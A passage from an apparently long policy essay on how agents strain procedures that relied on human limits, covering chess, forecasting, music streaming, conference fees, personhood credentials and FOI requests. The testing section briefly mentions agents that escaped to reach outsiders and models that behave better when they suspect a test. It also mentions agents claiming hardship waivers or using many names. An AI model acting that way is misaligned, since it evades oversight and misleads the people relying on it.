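| Ban and detect | Limited skill | Searches, surveillance, false accusations | A careful cheat leaves the same evidence as an expert |
| Separate tracks | Limited skill, in the human track | Having to declare how they used AI | People take software into the human track |
| Open admission | None | Falling behind if they lack good software | The procedure was supposed to measure people |
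| Proof of identity | One identity per person | Privacy, and access for those who can't enrol | People lend or rent out their identities |
| Slowing or batching | Slow reactions | Waiting | The advantage comes from better predictions |
| Charging for entry | Costly effort | Money, which poorer participants miss most | Even a poor entry is worth more than the fee |
| Naming a responsible person | Intentions and something to lose | Liability for an agent's mistakes | The named person has nothing to lose |

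Fixing one weakness in a procedure can leave others in place. Suppose the council with forty garden plots accepts applications for a week and then draws lots, which is a kind of batching. Applying quickly no longer helps, but if two thousand applications arrive, the sixty residents who would actually use a plot can expect to win only about one between them (40 × 60/2,000 = 1.2). A man who invents forty residents also gets forty extra entries in the draw. The council still needs an identity check and something to replace the effort that applying used to take.

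Bans have worked best where officials could look for the software itself. Arbiters search chess players for phones, Riot inspects players' computers, and ICML hid phrases that only a chatbot was likely to repeat. Where officials can judge only the quality of someone's play, they catch careless and greedy cheaters, and a lower threshold for suspicion would also catch honest experts.

### Chess with engines allowed

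Correspondence chess players have days to think about each move, and a tournament can last for years. Nobody could watch them at home for that long, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) permits engines.

The American league CCLA lists the results of every world championship final up to the 32nd. In the first fifteen, which began between 1950 and 1996, players drew 26% to 49% of their games. They drew more than half in every later final, with a peak of 93% in the one that ended in 2019.

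In the 33rd final, 126 of the 136 games were draws (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). The other ten were wins against the former champion Aleksandr Dronov, who had died during the tournament. The ten players with those wins shared the title, and the six who had drawn with him finished half a point behind. By August 2026, 54% of the games in the 34th final had finished, all as draws (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*).

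For a while, players could still gain an edge over opponents who also used engines. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) recalls beating strong opponents by finding opening moves that the engines of the time undervalued. He won the 32nd final with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from a clerical error. In another game, he had to abandon a slow plan that he thought the engines could not foresee, because it needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have allowed his opponent to claim a draw.

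The championship now barely separates its finalists, though the effect on participation is mixed. Entries to the preliminary round rose from 180 in 2025 to 221 in 2026, but the ICCF could fill only 15 of the 17 places in the 34th final. In its norm tournaments, where players qualify for titles such as grandmaster, the number of players in the first half of the year fell from 504 to 406.

One remedy is to reward smaller advantages. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, announced a trial of a scoring system by Venceslav Rutar. A win counts 5–0, a draw in which one side has more material 3–1, and an equal draw 2–2. Nickel says the usual draw rate in many tournaments is about 98%. At that rate, only one or two of the trial's 78 games would be decisive. The new system will probably rank the players more clearly, but the ranking may mostly reflect differences between their engines.

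### Forecasts from people and machines

Open admission has gone better in forecasting. Metaculus, a website that collects predictions, lets both people and AI systems enter its Metaculus Cup. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes the cup as a contest of about fifty questions each season, such as who will win an election in Nepal. In the cup before summer 2026, people took the first two places and an AI from Preseen came third. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places (AFP 2026, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*), the first time an AI had won.

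Luck can strongly affect results over only fifty questions, and not every AI does this well. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) tracks simpler bots that Metaculus runs itself, which came 37th, 23rd and 33rd in three recent cups. A larger comparison suggests that the best human forecasters and the best bots are close in performance. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters led ten top bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. A year before the spring 2026 round, the gap had been 20 points.

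The bots in that comparison come from a separate tournament for software. Metaculus (2026) uses donations from AI companies to help cover entrants' model and search costs, so a developer doesn't need much money to compete. A software track is easy to run because hardly anyone would secretly enter a human forecaster, but a track for people would be much harder to police because a forecaster can ask a chatbot and submit its answer.

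Someone who wants to know who will win in Nepal benefits from a better forecast whoever made it, but hardly anyone needs another drawn game of correspondence chess. People who enter the forecasting cup to find out how good they are still lose something, because their rank now depends on how much AI the other entrants use.

### Keeping AI songs out of recommendations

The streaming service Deezer leaves AI-generated songs in its catalogue but labels them and keeps them out of its recommendations and its editors' playlists. It did this partly to find out who was listening. Moussallam, a researcher at the company, told Michigan Public (2025) that his team had wondered whether the songs were a new genre or appealed to younger people. But about 70% of the plays the songs still received were fraudulent. Typically, fraudsters upload songs and have bots play them to collect royalties.

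The label hasn't reduced the number of AI uploads. StereoNET's *AI music now accounts for half of Deezer uploads* (2026) reports almost 90,000 AI songs a day in June 2026, up from 10,000 in January 2025, and more than half of all uploads on peak days. AI songs' share of streams has also grown, from the roughly 0.5% that Deezer (2025) reported in September 2025 to between 1% and 3%.

Losing recommendations hardly matters to a fraudster whose listeners are bots. Music Business Worldwide's *60,000 AI tracks hit Deezer daily* (2026) reports that Deezer also excludes fraudulent streams when it divides royalties among artists. This should matter more because it removes the gain. Uploads have still kept rising, perhaps because making another song costs so little that a few undetected plays pay for it.

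The AI label is also a poor guide to fraud. According to Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* (2026), up to 85% of streams of AI songs were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% of all streams. If AI songs get at most 3% of streams, their fraudulent plays are at most 2.6% of all streams, or about a third of the fraud, and the rest involves other music. Musicians who honestly publish AI songs lose recommendations because of other uploaders' fraud, as do musicians whose own recordings Deezer's detector mistakes for AI.

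### Paying to submit

Academic organisers have tried to replace the effort of writing with money. IJCAI's *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025) introduced a $100 fee per paper at one of the main AI conferences. A paper is exempt if none of its authors appears on another submission. The fees go to the reviewers, whom IJCAI's *PPI Reviewer Benefits* sorts into gold, silver and bronze tiers.

IJCAI (2026) received 6,342 full submissions and accepted 858. Its programme chair, Diego Calvanese, credited the policy with helping to limit the number of submissions. The effect is hard to see from outside, because MyHuiban's *Conference Information* lists 5,404 submissions for 2025, about 15% fewer. The two counts may cover different tracks. The 2026 conference was also held jointly with its European counterpart, so submissions might have risen even more without the fee.

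A $100 fee is small compared with what a paper can do for a career. At IJCAI's acceptance rate of 13.5%, it should deter an average author only if acceptance is worth less than about $740 to her. Authors also overestimate their chances. Lawford cites a survey at a computer science conference in which the median author expected a 70% chance of acceptance, when the actual rate was about 25%. An author who expects a 70% chance will pay the fee if acceptance is worth more than about $143 to her.

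Fees are more of an obstacle to someone who submits thousands of papers. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) considers an attacker who floods a conference with AI-written papers. If the conference accepts a fixed share of submissions, the junk papers raise the number it accepts, which makes room for the attacker's real ones. At $100 each, 10,000 junk papers would cost $1 million. But under IJCAI's waiver, an attacker who invents a new author for every paper owes nothing unless someone checks that the authors exist.

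Fee waivers generally rely on the honesty of the people who claim them. The journal *Management Science* lets authors in financial hardship choose a waiver without giving a reason, according to INFORMS's *Submission Fee FAQ*. This is considerate to poor researchers, but an agent told to submit as cheaply as possible may claim the waiver every time.

Without waivers, fees burden the wrong people. *The Price of Peer Review?* (Zachariah, 2025) objects to IJCAI's flat $100 fee because it is a serious expense for many researchers outside rich laboratories. A student whose only paper lists a busy supervisor also has to pay. APPAM, which runs a policy journal, reduces its $100 fee to $40 for students.

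A fee may also send a paper elsewhere. Fourie points out that an author who skips a good journal can still try the next one down, so she gives up only the chance of doing better. If acceptance at the good journal is worth 100 points and sending the paper straight to the next one is worth 60, a 10% chance at the good journal is worth 0.1 × (100 − 60) = 4 points, before subtracting anything for the months of waiting. A fee equivalent to 5 points would therefore deter her. That saves one round of reviewing, unless she submits to a free journal of similar standing instead. In Fourie's census of economics journals, 68% of the top 50 charge a fee, compared with 2% of the bottom 50, so authors deterred by fees have many free journals to choose from.

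### Rationing instead of charging

Quotas limit submissions without charging for them. Lawford lists several that began in 2026. One is arXiv's limit of two papers a month per submitter from 1 October, after submissions there had nearly doubled in two years to 40,363 a month. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, limits authors to 12 papers for 2027, or three if they have never had a paper accepted there or at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS. It will reject excess papers at random, so an author who exceeds the limit may lose their best one.

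A quota is easier than a fee for authors to respond to sensibly, because they only have to know which of their papers is best. A fee requires them to know how likely a paper is to succeed, and the overconfidence survey shows that most don't. Lawford cites evidence from ICML that authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than the reviewers' scores did.

He also works out when a quota selects better papers than a fee that produces the same amount of reviewing. Suppose each author has M papers and may submit K, and all authors' papers are equally good on average. If the fee leaves every author something worth submitting, the quota does at least as well when

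CV² ≥ K / ((M − K)(M + 1)),

where CV measures how unequally the fee weighs on different authors (the standard deviation divided by the mean). With ten papers and two places, CV has to be only about 0.15. Researchers' budgets surely differ by more than that, so quotas look like the better choice, as long as authors can rank their work and can't submit under other names.

Authors can partly avoid a quota without inventing fake identities. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) argues that well-known researchers would take their names off their weaker papers and let their co-authors submit them. *California Management Review* found its caps insufficient and added a fee in September 2026. ICLR announced author limits for 2027, but *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* predicts it will still get more than 60,000 submissions.

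### Proving that someone is a person

Quotas, fee waivers and lotteries all need a way to stop one person from posing as many. A website could ask for passports, but then it would know who everybody was. A personhood credential is meant to show that a user is a real person, and the same one as last time, without showing which person. It could work like this:

1. A resident shows an issuer, such as a government office, that she is a person who hasn't enrolled before.
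2. Her phone creates a secret number s and sends the issuer a scrambled version, which the issuer adds to a public list.
3. When the council's website asks for proof, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This is a calculation that shows she knows the secret behind some entry on the list without revealing which entry.
4. Her phone also sends a number n = H(s, site), and proves that it used the same secret. H is a hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the result.

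Her number is always the same on the council's site, so the council can refuse a second application. Her number on a poker site is different, so the two sites can't match their records. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) requires that the records stay unmatchable even if the websites and the issuer collude.

The credential can't prove that its holder is the one using it. She can hand her phone to an agent or rent it to a stranger, as hundreds of people lent their identity documents to the Siberian poker group. The credential would still make cheating more expensive, because a site that bans her number bans her permanently, and the operator then has to find another willing person. If renting a credential costs $50, a marketplace that takes back a $100 gain has to catch 67% of offences to deter them, compared with 98% when a new account costs $2. Mistaken bans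 would also be permanent, so an innocent poker player banned for playing too well could never open another account on that site.

If she loses her phone, a thief who gets the secret from it can calculate her number for every site and find all her accounts. If the issuer gives her a new secret, she looks like a new person everywhere, so anyone can get a new identity by pretending to lose a phone. Issuers can reduce this by cancelling the old entry and limiting replacements, but a limit is hard on people who really do lose their phones. Some people have no phone or passport to begin with. Identifying people by their bodies instead raises other privacy objections. In March 2024, Spain's data protection agency ordered Worldcoin, a company that enrolled people by scanning their irises, to stop collecting data there.

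The issuer also gains the power to refuse to enrol someone, or to add a thousand invented people to the list. Websites can't spot the fakes because they never see which entry a user has. Having several issuers protects people from a hostile one, but someone who enrols with three has three identities unless the issuers compare records, which puts more personal data at risk.

### Tying an agent to its principal

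An institution that admits agents needs to know whom to hold responsible for them. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt, Wills and colleagues (2024) proposed identifiers for individual running copies of an AI system. Signatures like those in the shopping protocols could tie such an identifier to a principal. For example, the resident would sign a permission, valid until 31 March, for her agent to apply for one plot, and the agent would sign the application.

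If a person doesn't want the council to know her name, a registry could keep it and reveal it only after a breach. A personhood credential would give her more privacy by hiding her identity from everyone, but then no one could find her to fine her. The registry could, however, leak its records or refuse to list a small developer's agents.

Sponsorship is weak when the sponsor has little to lose. A company with no assets can sponsor an agent, and so can someone who rents out her signature for $50, just as she might rent out a personhood credential. Requiring a deposit or insurance would put some money at risk. Sponsorship is most convincing on exchanges, where an agent has to trade through a broker that could lose its licence.

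### What the procedure is for

A test of human ability is useful only if a person produced the result, so its organisers have to exclude software or give it a separate track. When a procedure has some other purpose, its organisers can admit agents that serve that purpose. This difference explains much of what happened in the cases. Exchanges let programs trade because investors want someone to buy their shares and don't mind who. curl's maintainers accept flaws that AI has found because attackers could use those flaws however they were found. In correspondence chess, by contrast, engines have made the title poor evidence of its holders' ability.

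Admitting agents doesn't remove the need for protection. Exchanges still needed automatic limits, and curl's maintainers still had to read every report. A procedure for sharing out things like garden plots or concert tickets can let software fill in the form, but it has to make sure that each person gets only one share. A personhood credential would help with this even if an agent used it, but it would hardly help in a chess tournament, where the organisers already know who the players are.

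Organisers also can't infer from the purpose what they can enforce. If the ICCF banned engines, it would have to catch people who consult them at home over many months, and strong players who obeyed would lose to those who didn't. Allowing engines may therefore be the better choice for correspondence chess, even though it spoils the test. This argument is weaker for poker sites, because their customers pay to play against people and even an imperfect ban keeps some bots away.

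The hardest cases are procedures with two purposes. Scientists read a research paper to learn about a result, and the paper also helps its author get a job. A correct paper written by AI can be as useful to scientists as any other, but it is weak evidence of the author's ability. Journals can hardly accept such papers for one purpose and reject them for the other, but the people who use published papers can separate the two. A journal could judge the paper without asking who wrote it, and a university that wants to hire the author could ask her to explain it at a whiteboard.

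## How to test a procedure before agents arrive

Most of the institutions described so far discovered which human limits their rules depended on only after software had removed them. The curl maintainers, for example, learned how much work the effort of finding a bug had been saving them when people began to skip it. An organiser can look for such dependence earlier, in six steps:

1. Write down what the rule is for.
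2. Name the human limit it needs.
3. Suppose that limit gone, and work out what an ordinary user and a greedy one would then do.
4. Ask who would notice, how soon, and who would bear the loss in the meantime.
5. Let real agents try a copy of the procedure.
6. Decide in advance which measurement will trigger a change, and what the change will be.

Anyone who knows the procedure well can do most of this on paper. Only the trial needs software.

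### Asking a council for its records

Under Britain's freedom of information (FOI) law, anyone may ask a public body for information it holds. Asking is normally free, and the body has 20 working days to reply. Suppose a council wants to know whether this procedure will still work when residents use AI agents.

The test starts with the law's purpose. Australia's equivalent law aims to increase public participation in government and scrutiny of what it does, according to Parliament of Australia's *Key issues*. By that standard, an extra request from someone who wants to know something is a success. The council should therefore count how many people get the information they need and how long they wait, rather than treat a rise in requests as a failure in itself.

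The procedure relies mainly on the effort of making a request. A resident had to know that she could ask, work out which office held the records and write a letter. It also relies on one identity per person, because a public body can refuse repeated requests from the same person only if it recognises her. A less obvious assumption is that requests are quick to read. The cost limit lets the council refuse a request if finding the information would take too long, but the calculation leaves out the time staff spend reading the request, which hardly mattered when people wrote short letters. Staff now tell the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), that requests made with AI can be very long and repetitive, and that it is harder to tell what the person wants (ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*).

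Some evidence already shows what happens without these limits. FOI requests to UK government departments rose by 21% in 2025, from 38,536 to 46,545. Rosenbaum (2026), in *Asking for more*, thinks AI is probably one cause, because chatbots suggest FOI requests to people who ask for help with a public body. An ICO poll estimated that AI tools had suggested about an eighth of recent requests. If that share held for the departments, and none of those people would have asked otherwise, AI would account for about 5,800 of the 8,000 extra requests. The true number is probably lower, because some of them would surely have asked anyway.

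For the greedy user, the council can use figures from Scotland, where a separate commissioner hears appeals against refusals. The Scottish Information Commissioner's *New measure aims to protect FOI rights from danger of 'AI overload'* (2026) reports that two people sent 120 appeals in two months, and that there was evidence AI had generated all of them. Together they averaged 60 a month, compared with about 49 a month from all of Scotland the previous year.

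Next, the council works out how soon it would notice. Suppose it gets 90 requests a month and its staff have time for 110. If requests rise by 21%, it gets 109 and just copes. If each request also takes 20% longer to handle, the work equals about 131 of the old requests, and the queue grows by 21 a month. After t months, a new request waits about

21t/110 months.

Twenty working days is roughly one month, so the council starts missing its deadline after a little over five months. Until then, its published figures show every reply arriving on time. They may look good for longer, because the 20 days restart when the council asks a resident to clarify her request (mySociety, *New ICO guidance*, 2026).

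The staff would probably suspect AI sooner, from the style of the letters. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 surges in demand, across 11 jurisdictions, that officials or reputable outsiders had attributed to AI. In 87% of them, AI mainly helped people produce sophisticated text with little effort. But officials can recognise long AI-written letters more easily than forms that software has filled in with a few words, so the collection may miss surges of such forms. Everyone else in the queue waits longer without being able to see why, so they are unlikely to complain about the cause.

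### The trial and the trigger

For the trial, the council could give 40 volunteers the same task, such as finding out what it spends on playground repairs, and give half of them an agent. Some volunteers should be people who find official letters difficult. The council would compare how many people in each group got the answer and how much staff time each answer took. It would also tell some agents to get as much as they can, under as many names as the website accepts.

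The council should run all these tests on a copy of the website with invented records and no internet connection, so that the agents can't reach outsiders as the UK AI Security Institute's agents did. Newer models more often suspect that they are being tested, so the agents may behave better in the trial than they will in March.

A test that finds no misbehaviour can still miss a fairly common problem. If an agent misbehaves in a fraction f of runs, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n runs is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when f is about 3/n. After 30 clean runs, the true rate could still be 10%, and the council needs about 300 clean runs to lower that figure to 1%. That many runs is practical with agents but not with human volunteers. The results apply only to the models the council tested, so it has to repeat the runs when residents switch to new ones, much as trading firms must retest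 an algorithm after a material change.

The trigger should be the length of the queue, since the deadline figures change too late. The council might decide to act when two month-end counts in a row show more than half a month's work waiting. In the example, that happens at the end of the fourth month, more than a month before replies become late. The council could then move staff from other work, publish the records people ask for most, and invite anyone with several requests to choose which comes first. Deadline figures can fall sharply once they start to drop. Local Government Lawyer reports that the ICO handled 98% of data protection complaints within six months in 2024–25 and 69% a year later, after a large rise in demand.

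A queue also has the advantage that nobody has to decide whether AI wrote anything.

The Scottish commissioner has a response ready, but no numerical trigger for it. Since June 2026, he has been able to limit a person to five appeals under investigation at once and hold the rest until one is finished. He had not used this power when he announced it. It would have dealt with the two people who sent 120 appeals, unless they had spread them over 24 names, with five under each. The commissioner decides case by case when to apply the limit, so he can spare a busy journalist with eight good appeals. The same discretion could let a less fair official slow down a critic, and a published trigger would make that harder.

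### Comments on a proposed regulation

The same steps give a different answer for the comments US agencies invite from the public when they propose a regulation. Agencies use the comments to learn about facts and objections they have missed, not to count votes, so the thousandth copy of a letter adds little. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022) describes campaigns that were already sending some agencies millions of comments before chatbots. Staff could group the identical letters and read one of each.

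That shortcut relied on campaigns not rewording every letter, but AI now does the rewording for them. GAO, the congressional auditor, found in 2026 that AI-generated comments were making it harder for the IRS, the tax agency, to identify duplicates, and that the IRS had no policy for AI-generated comments.

In 2025, an air quality agency in Southern California received 20,000 comments against a rule to encourage heat pumps (QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026)). It contacted roughly 175 of the senders, and three of the five who replied said they had not sent a comment, according to Planning Magazine. Five replies are too few to estimate the share of false comments, which could be anywhere between about 15% and 95% even if the five were a random sample. The agency has not established that AI wrote the comments, but it mostly needs to know whether the named people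 agreed to them. By that standard, an objection that a resident asked a chatbot to put into good English is a real comment, but one that a person typed and sent under her name without her agreement is not.

An agency could therefore group comments by the point they make and ask a larger sample of senders to confirm their comments. A bill in the US House of Representatives (2026) would provide for labels on mass comments and policies on computer-generated ones.

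### People whom the forms defeated

A council that tests only for harm will miss how agents can help its residents. Schmitz and colleagues divide the burden of dealing with government into learning the rules, doing the paperwork and coping with the stress of repeated contact with officials. An agent can explain a rule in plain language, find a missing document and make follow-up calls. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* reports that UK regulators see particular promise in agents for people with disabilities or limited digital skills.

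Agents can also help people persist. According to Rosenbaum, when someone challenges a UK government body's refusal to release information, an internal review now at least partly reverses the refusal 28% of the time. People who ask for a review probably have better cases than those who give up, but some who give up would have won too.

Suppose 1,000 residents are entitled to a £500 grant, but 400 of them don't apply because the form is too difficult. If agents help 300 of those 400 to apply, the cost rises from £300,000 to £450,000. The extra £150,000 goes to people who were always entitled to it, though the council might see their applications as a flood. Schmitz and colleagues note that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its budgets on how many people have claimed in the past, so agents that make forms easier to complete could throw off those budgets even if every claim is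 valid.

The effort of booking a garden plot favoured keen gardeners, but the effort of claiming a grant may exclude the people who need it most. But not every extra claim is a good one. Some German social courts largely blame AI for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025, and Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that claimants' chances of winning had improved. Residents who write their own letters also wait longer when other people's agents fill the queue.

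### Whether to write the rules early

Lawyers disagree about whether governments should write special rules for agents in advance. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, Easterbrook (1996) made the classic case against special law for a new technology, then the internet. He argued that a course on the law of the horse would collect cases about people who buy horses or get kicked by them, and miss the general law of sales and injuries. He also called his own predictions about computer networks worthless. Because lawmakers will make mistakes, he wanted any rights they grant to be easy to reverse.

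A law about robots also has to define "robot". Casey and Lemley (2020), in *You Might Be a Robot*, argue that no definition will stay right for long, and that California defined social media bots so broadly that a person with a smartphone might count as one. They would rather regulate "verbs, not nouns", meaning what someone does instead of what they are. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Weitzel, 2025) gives them some support, having examined 100 legal definitions of AI and found that a quarter of the jurisdictions surveyed use one that would cover a sundial.

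Four UK regulators took a similar view of agents in a March 2026 paper. According to Digital Watch's summary, they hold that existing law already applies and that no regulator will accept "my agent did it" as a defence. The ICO also considers existing FOI principles "generally capable" of dealing with AI. It points out that requests made through social media are generally valid, even though nobody planned for them when the law came into force in 2005.

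The best evidence for waiting comes from Washington State, which acted early. Commercial firms had been using programs that could send hundreds of records requests in an hour, according to Kent Reporter's *Legislature shines spotlight on public records requests, costs*. In 2017, the state let agencies refuse a "bot request" if it was one of several from the same requester within 24 hours and answering them would seriously disrupt other work. The legislature had described the bots of its day accurately, but residents later began drafting requests with AI. MRSC, which advises local governments in the state, wrote in May 2026 that the rule has "limited applicability" and does not cover a person who uses AI this way.

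Australia's attempt to restrict freedom of information (FOI) requests failed for lack of evidence as well as votes. A 2025 bill would have banned anonymous requests and allowed fees. Ministers defended it partly by pointing to AI bots, but Johnson (2025) reports in *No bots about it* that officials could not identify any request made by a bot. The officials told a parliamentary committee that the bill had "one eye on the future" and cited Washington's rule, which they said had followed a flood of requests to election workers in 2020. Washington had in fact passed the rule in 2017. The Australian government dropped the bill in March 2026 after broad opposition, according to SBS.

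Supporters of early action can reply that waiting also commits a government to a particular response. Schmitz and colleagues note that an office can quickly introduce a fee or require an in-person visit, while redesigning a service or building a digital identity system can take years. In the council example, five months pass between the start of the surge and the first late replies. A council that has prepared nothing can then only add obstacles, which deter poorer residents most.

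Case-by-case law also develops only when somebody brings a case, and a resident whose reply comes three weeks late is unlikely to sue. Amazon sued over Perplexity's shopping agent, but the main questions are still open. Even a law that clearly applies to AI-written requests can leave an office without enough staff to answer them. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* notes that Britain's grounds for refusing FOI requests were not designed with machine-made requests in mind.

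Still, waiting has done less harm than you might expect from this argument. Schmitz and colleagues describe the effects so far as moderate, and expect fees and similar obstacles to contain most surges. They worry more about the people those obstacles will exclude.

The objections to early rules are strongest against rules that depend on a definition of an agent. They hardly apply to counting a queue or limiting how many appeals one person can have open, because both work the same way for everyone. Even Easterbrook wanted changes where he could see a general rule failing. He complained that people were hoarding internet domain names under a first-come, first-served system, and suggested auctions. A council can therefore start measuring and preparing now, and define an agent only when a case requires it. An exchange can't wait for a case, because a faulty program like Knight Capital's does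 its damage in minutes.

### Where the precedents stop

The council can learn less from chess and poker than their long experience suggests, because a game has one main purpose and its organiser can exclude anyone who spoils it. Chess.com can close a cheat's account, but a council can't exclude a resident in the same way. In Britain, a request doesn't become invalid because AI wrote it, so the council couldn't refuse one on that basis even if it had a perfect AI detector.

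An agent may also be the only practical help a resident has, just as a father may rely on his daughter to fill in his forms. Public offices have to deal with people through such helpers, while online marketplaces are still arguing in court about whether they must do the same. An office may not be able to require proof of identity either. MRSC's *Public Records Act* explains that Washington State agencies must accept requests however they arrive and usually can't ask who is making them.

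The older bots also did only one job. A poker bot banned from one site may move to another, but it won't write to the gambling regulator. An agent told to get a damp council flat repaired might request the inspection records, file a complaint, appeal a refusal, write to a councillor and prepare a court claim. Each office could test its own procedure and find nothing wrong, because its test wouldn't show work moving from one office to the next.

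Suppose the council refuses 200 requests a year and 5% of those residents appeal to the commissioner, who then gets 10 appeals. If agents raise that share to 50%, the commissioner gets 100 appeals, even though the council receives no more requests than before. A useful trial would therefore follow one resident's problem through every office that might hear about it, so those offices would have to run the trial together.

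Schmitz and colleagues found no clear sign of agents navigating government websites on their own. In almost all their cases, people used AI to write the text and handled the rest themselves. But their method depends on someone noticing AI use and reporting it publicly, and a clerk who received a correctly completed short form would see no sign that an agent had filled it in.
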